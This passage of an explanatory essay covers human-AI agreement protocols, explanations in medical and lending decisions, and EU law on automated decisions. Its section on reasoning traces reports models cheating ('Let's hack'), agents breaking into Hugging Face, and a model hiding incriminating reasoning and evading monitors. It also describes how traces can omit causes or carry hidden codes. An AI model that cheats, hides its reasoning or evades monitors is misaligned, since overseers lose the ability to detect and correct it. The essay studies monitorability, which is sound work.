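| Unremarkable | Abnormal | 20 | 8 |
| Unremarkable | Normal | 40 | 2 |

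The next patient has a suspicious examination and a normal blood test. The doctor estimates the risk at 60%, because 24 of the 40 patients with suspicious examinations were ill. The program estimates it at 13%, because eight of the 60 with normal blood tests were ill. The program can infer from the doctor's figure that the examination was suspicious, since she would otherwise have said 17%. It then uses the second row and changes its estimate to 30%. The doctor can infer from the new estimate that the blood test was normal, since the program would have calculated 90% if it had been abnormal. She changes her estimate to 30% too.

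They each use the other's number as a clue to the evidence behind it, rather than meeting in the middle at about 37%. This works only because each knows what number the other would have given in every other case. A patient who gets "13%" from a program doesn't know what number it would have given if her blood test had been different.

A person and a machine can also agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose a doctor knows a patient's blood type and a program has a record of the type of blood in a bag. Each is equally likely to be A or B, and the transfusion is safe only if the types match. Both put the chance of a match at 50%. They agree immediately, and exchanging probabilities would never add any information. If they shared the blood types instead, they could tell whether the transfusion was safe.

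*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that agreement does make both parties accurate under a condition called *rectangle substitutes*. Roughly, each party's evidence must be worth less once the other's is known. The blood example fails this condition because each blood type is useless alone, but the two together settle the answer. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves a weaker result without any such condition: perfect reasoners who agree are at least as accurate as the best linear formula that uses both sets of evidence. This guarantee doesn't help in the blood example, where no linear formula beats 50%. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) finds that the value of an agreed decision can fall exponentially as a problem requires more communication.

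### How long would agreement take?

Aumann's theorem doesn't limit how long the conversation can take. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) proved that if two perfect reasoners have the same starting beliefs, their estimates will probably come within *ε* of each other after they exchange about 1/*ε*² bits, however much each of them knows. Ignoring constant factors, that is 100 bits to come within ten percentage points and 10,000 to come within one.

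Neither doctors nor programs reason perfectly, so *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect reasoning with *conversation calibration*, a requirement that people can check against records. For every pair of consecutive answers, the share of patients who turn out to be ill should be close to the second answer. Among the patients for whom the doctor said 60% and the program then answered 30%, for example, about 30% should be ill. Forecaster A in the earlier no-free-lunch example would fail this requirement if it answered 90% after B had said 40%, because the outcome in those cases was always no.

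This requirement is enough to limit how long the conversation can last. If 30% of those patients are ill, the doctor's 60% has an average squared error of 0.30 and the program's 30% has an error of 0.21. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between their answers, and the same holds for any gap. As long as the two are ten points or more apart in at least a tenth of cases, each further round reduces the average error over all patients by at least 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. Squared error lies between 0 and 1, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. In general, the limit is 1/(*ε*²*δ*) rounds, where *δ* is the share of cases in which they may fail to agree.

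No doctor would go through 1,000 rounds, but this is a worst case, and most conversations would presumably end much sooner. Collina and colleagues also describe a version in which each party names only the treatment it would choose. This version takes at most 1/(*εδ*) rounds, or 100 with the same figures, where *ε* now measures how much better one treatment seems than the other.

But sharing only a choice can lose information. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which two perfect reasoners hold three pieces of evidence between them. They end up using all three if they exchange probabilities. If they exchange only their choices, the first piece of evidence fixes every later choice, and they settle on the wrong choice in a quarter of cases.

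Shi and colleagues then tested pairs of AI agents that each saw half of a small maze. Agents that stated probabilities often did no better than agents that named the next move, because the models' probabilities were badly calibrated. Correcting the probabilities with data from earlier mazes at least doubled the success rate after four rounds. For GPT-5.4-nano, however, a crude rule that relied on the correct move nearly always being down or right did about as well. When agents sent their whole responses, including their reasoning, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the full map.

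The larger obstacle is the person. Collina and colleagues can convert any prediction program into one that is approximately calibrated in this sense, whoever it talks to, but the theorem holds only if the doctor is calibrated too. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, workers gave the AI's evidence too little weight. People can also reach agreement by giving in. Noorani and colleagues had 50 online workers estimate the number of shapes in a picture with help from an AI that listed possible answers. With one version of the AI, workers who started with the right answer abandoned it 5% of the time when the AI's list included it and 35% of the time when it didn't.

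Noorani and colleagues also object to agreement as a goal because it treats the person and the AI as equals, when only the person is accountable for the decision and can choose whether to consult the AI. They would rather limit the AI's mistakes, whether or not the two agree. This seems the better aim for critical decisions, since a disagreement that neither can resolve may be a good reason to order another test.

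### More parties and more goals

A hospital decision can involve a patient, several doctors, an insurer and more than one program, and they may not start with the same beliefs. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops that assumption and proves that perfectly rational parties can still agree with high probability after a number of messages on the order of

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(*ε*²*δ*²).

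Here *M* is the number of tasks they must agree on, *N* is the number of parties, and *D* is the number of possible situations in the largest task. *ε* is how close they must come, and *δ* is the chance that they fail.

The first term, which has no equivalent in Aaronson's result, arises because the parties start from different beliefs. It grows very fast because the number of possible states does. A patient file with 20 yes-or-no entries has about a million possible states, and one with 30 has about a billion. Going from two parties to ten multiplies the first term by 25 and the second by 78,125. Going from one task to ten multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 1,000.

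These figures are upper limits, so the parties might agree sooner. But Nayebi also proves a lower limit, so there is no general shortcut when the number of tasks or parties is exponentially large. Parties with limited computing power and noisy messages face further exponential delays. Nayebi considers the basic model a best case and concludes that anything inefficient in it should be avoided in practice.

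The result is less discouraging for a hospital than it sounds, because it covers agreement on every task in a list. A doctor and a program deciding on a biopsy need to agree on only one probability, and most entries in the patient's file are irrelevant to it. The result is more discouraging for anyone who hopes one AI system could reach agreement with millions of people about everything they want.

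### Why agreeing on the facts isn't enough

Suppose the woman with the suspicious mammogram, her doctor and the program all estimate her risk of cancer at 5%. She and the hospital can still disagree about the biopsy if she considers a missed cancer 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy and the hospital considers it only nine times as bad. Exchanging probabilities can't resolve this disagreement, because the probabilities are already the same.

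The agreement protocols depend on an outcome that eventually shows whose forecasts were closer. A biopsy or a later illness can show that 5% was too low for patients like her, but nothing that happens to her will show that 49 is right and 9 is wrong. When Collina and colleagues have the parties exchange treatment recommendations instead of probabilities, they assume that both judge the treatments by the human's preferences. That is reasonable, but it settles the question of values before the conversation starts. The theorem would no longer apply if the program followed an insurer's preferences.

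Some apparent disagreements about values are really about facts. The woman may fear the biopsy because she thinks it requires a general anaesthetic, and change her mind when she learns that it usually doesn't. Her preferences are also facts about her, so a program could estimate them and she could correct the estimates. She wouldn't need technical training to say she would rather wait six months than have the needle now. But she couldn't tell whether the program's 5% was well calibrated, and someone with authority would still have to decide what happens when her preferences conflict with the hospital's budget.

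### Teaching people what a machine has learned

In all these protocols, both sides already have names for what they are discussing, but a program that outperforms people may rely on patterns that nobody has named. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for such patterns in AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself.

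They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned late. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered. They then searched the network's internal activity for a simple pattern that was consistently stronger or consistently weaker along the preferred sequence, and treated any such pattern as a candidate concept.

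Most candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts whose examples could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose the right move in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that AlphaZero's games accounted for better than games between human grandmasters did, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

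Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or explain the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
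| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero took two moves to reach the same square. It first attacked with the bishop so that the opponent would push a pawn, then retreated. The pushed pawn left the opponent's king exposed, which made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen several moves later. One grandmaster called an idea from this concept useful but "not natural".

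Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. This is encouraging, since grandmasters have so little left to learn, but the study had no comparison group that practised on ordinary AlphaZero puzzles. The grandmasters may have just learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero, and only indirectly whether they would win more games.

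The study comes close to a standard that Donald Michie set in 1988. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, Michie called a system an *ultra-strong* learner if it could communicate what it had learned in a form that measurably improved people's own performance. The test is useful because it doesn't rely on people's impression that they have understood. The result also depends on who is learning. The grandmasters could learn from a few bare examples because they already knew so much else about chess, but a beginner shown the same puzzles would probably learn nothing.

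### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters could use AlphaZero's ideas without words for them, but two doctors discussing a patient would need words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent new words for machine concepts. Their premise is that machines categorize the world differently from people, so a familiar label can mislead. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found that one unit in a network tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new name would have reminded researchers that what the unit tracked probably differed from human sentiment in ways they had yet to discover.

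They tried the idea by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary. They adjusted only the numbers that represented each word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until a prompt containing the word had the intended effect. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied. A third stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, and they used it to study what kinds of answer the model rated highly.

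One objection is that ordinary language can already describe anything, if at greater length. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people could also manage without the word "house", but they would have to describe a house every time and could never form the word "houseboat". Another objection is that machines' concepts will come to match ours as machines improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite from machines that outperform people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives this view some support. In a chess model that plays at grandmaster level, the early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. The deeper layers, which contribute more to the model's strength, encoded them with only 50% to 65% accuracy. But this compares parts of one model, so it doesn't show what happens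 as models improve.

The experiments with new words are better evidence of control than of understanding. People already knew what a long answer was, and the new word gave them a more precise way to ask for one. A word for a concept that only the machine has lets people refer to the concept but doesn't teach them what it means. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, and add that a new word can succeed only if the learner can grasp its meaning.

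Suppose a mammography program relies on a pattern of shadows that has no name. Radiologists might learn to see the pattern from a few dozen examples, as the grandmasters did, and name it. The name could then appear in a patient's report, and a second radiologist could check the scan and dispute whether the pattern was there. The name would mean no more to the patient than "spiculated mass" does now, until someone told her how often women with that pattern turn out to have cancer.

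## Do explanations let people check a machine's reasoning?

A radiologist who has learned to recognise the pattern of shadows a program uses can look for it on the scan herself, but most people who receive a program's decision have only the explanation that comes with it. An explanation is *persuasive* if it makes people accept the decision, *faithful* if it correctly describes how the program reached the decision, and *checkable* if it lets the reader find out whether the decision is right. It can have any of these properties without the others.

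*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a persuasive error, one of several that Qazi and colleagues planted in their trial. A woman had drooping eyelids and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical test of her muscles. The physicians had never received results from such a test, so they could have caught the mistake by checking the file.

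### Four ways to explain a refused loan

Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan to a woman who earns £30,000 a year, owes £12,000 and has missed two payments in the past year. The bank could explain the refusal in four common ways.

It could give *weights on the inputs*, which show how strongly each fact counted for or against her. If the program is too complex to read, a method such as LIME slightly varies her details many times, records how the program's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula might show that the missed payments counted most against her, followed by her debts. The formula only approximates the program, and only for applicants similar to her.

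The bank could instead use a *simple model that is its own explanation*. It might give one point for every £1,000 of income, take away one for every £1,000 of debt and five for each missed payment, and lend to anyone with at least 10 points. The woman has 30 − 12 − 10 = 8, so she would be refused. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for using models like this in serious decisions. An explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the model, the bank could use the explanation instead. Rudin also argued that simple models are often just as accurate on records of this kind. For example, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as a commercial score used in US courts.

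A third option is to report the *smallest change that would alter the result*, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. Under the points formula, the woman would have got the loan with £2,000 less debt, £2,000 more income or one fewer missed payment. She then knows what to do next. But the bank chooses which change to report, and with a more complex program it could mention her debts but not that a different postcode would also have reversed the decision.

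Finally, a language model could write a *chain of reasoning*, such as "She already owes 40% of her income and has missed two payments, so she would struggle to repay another loan."

| Explanation | Is it faithful? | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the inputs | Roughly, for cases like hers | Whether the bank has her details right |
| Simple model | Yes | Her details and the arithmetic |
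| Smallest change | Yes, but it may omit other changes | Whether the result really changes, if the bank lets her run the program again |
| Chain of reasoning | She can't tell | The facts and logic in the text |

The law may require the bank to give her reasons, but none of these explanations would show whether she would have repaid the loan. Even the points formula, which shows exactly how the bank decided, lets her check only that the bank followed its own rule.

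### Three experiments

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people decide when to trust an AI. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. They chose reviews and questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the workers, so workers could gain little by copying it. Some workers saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for an answer.

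Workers with the AI were more accurate than either workers or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not detectably improve their accuracy further. On the beer reviews, workers alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when workers saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when workers also saw highlights supporting its answer. Explanations tended to make workers accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Highlights chosen by one of the researchers did no better than automatic ones.

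The book reviews were an exception. When the AI misclassified one, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most people could classify these reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes may have taught workers to rely on the AI less.

Doctors did little better at using explanations to spot a faulty program. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure. An AI estimated how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers had deliberately trained some versions to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap,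 which coloured the parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on.

| AI's predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%. With biased predictions, adding the heatmap recovered 2.3 points of accuracy before rounding (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so it could have helped modestly or not at all. Yet the heatmaps did reveal the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A heatmap shows which part of an image a program used but not how it interpreted that part, so a clinician who sees colour over a rib might assume that the program was using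 the lung behind it.

A program can write out what it concluded from each finding. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI, and the others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The ranges in the table depend on whether the text that came with the diagnosis was correct.

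| GPT-4's advice | Gain over no AI | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| Five diagnoses, briefly justified | 2.5 points | 63–80% (first on the list) | 75–88% (first on the list) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% | 91–94% |

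Spitzer and colleagues concluded that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. They still scored 7.2 points higher, partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason step by step (80% of cases) than when it didn't (75%).

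The results still favoured reasoning after a statistical adjustment for the accuracy of the advice. But reasoning had no significant effect when GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format. That comparison is fairer but leaves out cases where the AI's help mattered more. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists, so the reasoning didn't produce synergy.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

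Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the experiment with beer and book reviews, offer a reason why explanations so often disappoint. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps people outperform the AI only if it makes the answer easy to verify.

Their main example is a maze. If a program reports only that there is a way through, a person must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the path, she can check it in seconds and save her effort for mazes where the line runs into a wall. She can do this even if the program found the path by a lucky guess, so an explanation can be checkable without being faithful to how the program reached its answer.

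Even an AI that is usually wrong can help if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but she can always tell when it is right. She accepts those answers and works out the others herself, so she is right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of cases.

An explanation can also let people check one answer but not the other. A path to an exit proves that a maze has one, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that it has none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them is little help. The program would have to show the shortest path to each.

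Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer. People with explanations failed to achieve synergy in 21 of these, including Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals, and in the other three they also achieved it without explanations. In the other five results, the explanation did allow verification, and people achieved synergy in all of them. The pattern is very consistent, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were already public, and five successes is a small number.

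The theory fits the experiment with reviews well. A highlighted compliment can't prove that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to list complaints. The theory fits the logic questions less well, since each has one demonstrably right answer and a short argument for that answer ought to be checkable. But the researchers had also written plausible arguments for the wrong options, and finding the flaw in one could take as long as answering the question. So whether a reader can check an explanation depends on their skill and time as well as on what it contains.

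The heatmaps also fit this argument, because clinicians can't confirm from a patch of colour that someone has pneumonia. Fok and Weld acknowledge that an explanation can sometimes help by exposing an obvious flaw, such as a lung cancer program that relies on something outside the lung. The biased programs had flaws of this kind, but clinicians followed their advice anyway.

The radiologists' results are harder to explain. Radiologists can check the scan for each finding that the reasoning mentions, so the theory seems to predict that they would reject more wrong diagnoses with the reasoning than with the answer alone, but they didn't. Fok and Weld could reply that checking the reasoning was still too much work. But almost any result could be explained that way, unless researchers first measured how quickly and accurately people can check each kind of explanation and then tested whether those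 measurements predicted who benefited.

Explanations can be more useful to someone testing a program than to a doctor with one patient. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a program that used many kinds of hospital record to predict deaths in intensive care. One of its strong predictors turned out to be a visit from a priest. If the pattern of religious visits changed, the program could misjudge patients' risk of dying, and doctors might treat them too late or unnecessarily. An auditor can look for such patterns across thousands of patients before anyone uses the program. She needs the explanation to be faithful, because a list of weights that left out the priest's visits would have hidden the problem. Berger and colleagues suggested in their review that doctors may also learn to recognise bad explanations if they find out which diagnoses were right.

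### Reading a model's working

Current language models often write a long chain of reasoning, called a *chain of thought* or *reasoning trace*, before they answer. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 wrote its reasoning for a reader, as part of its answer. A trace can reveal more because the model uses it as working memory.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Nearly all leading language models are *transformers*, networks that pass information up through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text. Results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through text the model has already written, so any long enough series of steps that each depend on the last must pass through the trace. On easier tasks, models don't need to write out their reasoning but often do, and some have written "Let's hack" while cheating.

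Developers can use an automated monitor to read traces and flag suspicious ones. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, and OpenAI later said that such a monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could easily lose this advantage. If training rewards only correct answers, a model's written reasoning may drift away from ordinary language. If training also rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave out its real reasons. New network designs could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Even on a hard task, the part of the reasoning that would reveal misbehavior may be short enough to keep out of the text.

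Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test. In the loan example, they would look like this:

- The program settles on a refusal and then makes up reasons for it. Researchers can add a note to the file saying that the manager dislikes the applicant. If the note changes the decision but the trace never mentions it, the trace has left out a cause.
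- The program needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can alter the trace, for example by removing the missed payments, and see whether the decision changes accordingly.
- The exact wording carries a hidden code. Researchers can paraphrase the trace and see whether the program does worse.

Researchers can also test whether a trace helps to predict what a model will do. In the test used in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a second model reads the first model's answer and trace, then predicts how the first would answer a slightly different question. If the loan program's trace lists the woman's debts as the reason for its decision, a reader should be able to predict what the program would decide if her debts were smaller. If such predictions are right 60% of the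 time without the trace and 80% with it, the trace has halved the errors. A separate test measures *monitorability*, which is whether a monitor that reads only the trace can detect that something, such as the manager's note, influenced the answer.

Measurements from late 2026 mostly suggest that traces are becoming harder to rely on. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that its September model, GPT-6 Astra, could control its trace better than the previous model and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to, although it broke safety and security restrictions less often overall. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such measurements.

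Other companies have noticed similar problems. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind finds its newest leading model harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its traces remain readable. Anthropic has also raised concerns, but its internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have improved in more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so outsiders can't easily compare them.

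Models may continue to get harder to monitor through their reasoning traces. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that better base models and some design changes let models do more reasoning without writing it down, while later training can give them more control over what they write. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) shows that developers can train models to write more informative traces, even after those traces have become less useful. Nobody yet knows how well this improvement would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

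A trace is therefore better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If the woman's postcode appears in the loan program's trace, the bank has something to investigate. But her postcode may have affected the decision even if the trace includes only her debts. The bank might also be unable to read the full trace, because developers are reluctant to release material that competitors could use to train their own models.

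### Answers that a computer can check

In mathematics, as with the path through the maze, a reader can often check an answer without trusting the model's account of how it found it. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an AI model, many with proofs that a computer can check. In such a *formal proof*, every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A checking program, such as the one in the proof assistant Lean, tests each step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

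A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The proof involved too many cases to check by hand, and some mathematicians doubted it. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005, which removed the doubts but still gave no short reason why four colours are enough.

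People still have to check that the computer has proved what they meant. Suppose a hospital wants proof that a program lists patients in order of urgency. If the formal statement requires only that nobody on the list comes before a more urgent patient, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The statement must also require every patient to appear exactly once.

This kind of check suits critical decisions where people can define exactly what counts as correct beforehand. Engineers used formal proof to check safety software for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. A hospital could demand a proof that an insulin pump's software never orders more than a set maximum dose, and a benefits agency could check that each award follows from the legal formula and the income on file. These checks wouldn't show that the maximum dose is safe for a particular patient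 or that the recorded income is right.

A mammogram alone cannot prove that a woman has cancer, a criminal record alone cannot prove that a defendant will return to court, and an old satellite image alone cannot prove that a building is still a military site. Only further evidence can settle these questions.

Part of a decision may be provable even when the rest isn't. A computer can prove that a 5% risk of cancer is above a woman's 2% threshold for a biopsy, but not that either number is right for her.

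## What can overseers, affected people and courts demand by law?

A computer can prove that a bank followed its own lending formula, but most people with a stake in a refused loan need other information. Suppose the woman who scored 8 points when she needed 10 had missed only one payment, but the credit agency that supplied her record had confused her with someone of the same name and listed two. With the correct record, she would have scored 13 and got the loan.

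| Party | What they must decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Whether to override this refusal | When the program tends to fail, and what to check in this file |
| Applicant | Whether to appeal, and on what grounds | Which facts counted against her, and who can change the decision |
| Auditor | Whether the program and its reviewers work | The results for thousands of applicants, including the overrides |
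| Court | Who was responsible | What each person and company knew, did and could have done |

Overseers, affected people and courts each need different information. An auditor might find the same kind of mix-up in 200 of 10,000 applications and learn that loan officers had corrected only 12. That would be a serious finding about the bank, but the woman wouldn't learn from it that her own record was wrong. If she finds out about the false payment, she can appeal, but a court would still need to know whether the officer could realistically have noticed it.

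### When does a score count as a decision?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

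Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to escape it by having an officer sign every loan refusal. European regulators' guidance rules out token signatures and requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. But it doesn't settle how Article 22 applies when one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan.

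In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the details secret and argued that lenders made the decisions. If the court had accepted that argument, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation, and the lender couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated. The court also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, so people don't have to object before it protects them.

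The judgment doesn't define how strong the influence must be. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A lender that refused 60 of every 100 low-scoring applicants would be a harder case, and so would a child protection office like Allegheny County's, where call workers often departed from the score. Showing how much influence a score has requires the override records, which an applicant doesn't have.

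### What must a company explain?

In February 2025 the same court decided how much a company has to tell a person about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but Dun & Bradstreet refused to give details, citing trade secrets.

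The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a company might instead tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. A country can't exempt trade secrets in advance.

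The court's suggestion resembles a smallest-change explanation and, like one, can be accurate without revealing that the data are wrong. If the bank tells the woman that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, she will probably spot the mistake. If it tells her, just as truthfully, that she would have got it with a smaller debt, she may spend a year paying off the debt without learning that her record is wrong. She would do better to ask for the data as well as the explanation, which Article 15 also allows.

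### The AI Act's duties, and when they start

The GDPR gives the loan officer very little, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives more. It sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes most programs that assess people's credit. Article 13 requires the company that makes the program to give the bank instructions covering its accuracy, known circumstances in which it can cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the program effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the program.

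In a book chapter described by Universiteit Leiden (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink groups Article 14's requirements under three headings: the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment. The program's maker can meet these only in part, because it can build an override button but can't give a loan officer enough time to use it. A separate article therefore requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

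Regulators will also have to decide how to test whether a bank complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that the override button exists. Testing whether officers press it at the right times would require giving them files with known errors, as researchers have done with doctors.

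Under Article 86, the woman has a right to ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the program's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, this right covers decisions based on a program's output even if a person was involved, so it applies in some cases where Article 22 does not. It applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right.

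Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the duties for credit scoring and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards for high-risk AI.

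| Provision | Whom it mainly helps | When it applies to credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Applicant | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Loan officer | From 2 December 2027, with an exemption for older programs |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Applicant | Formally since 2 August 2026, but its effect before December 2027 is unclear |

Under the amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a program already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model are exempt too. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using an old scoring program indefinitely, and would have a reason to avoid redesigning it even if a redesign would make it more accurate.

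The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But the right covers only decisions that use a high-risk system, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so the woman can't yet rely on Article 86. She could reply that the Act's list of high-risk uses already includes credit scoring, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 but didn't. The GDPR is a safer basis for her request until a court settles the point.

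A patient may be entitled to less than a loan applicant, because Article 86 covers listed uses such as credit and hiring but not a mammography program that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

National authorities will be able to demand a program's documentation and data, which should give official auditors much of what they need. Outside researchers and journalists will not have this power. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which can show a court what the program recommended and when, but not why the officer agreed.

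The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, will also help courts. It treats software as a product, lets a court order a company to disclose evidence, and in some cases lets the court presume that the product was defective. It covers injuries and property damage but not purely financial losses, so it could help a patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software, though not the woman who lost her loan.

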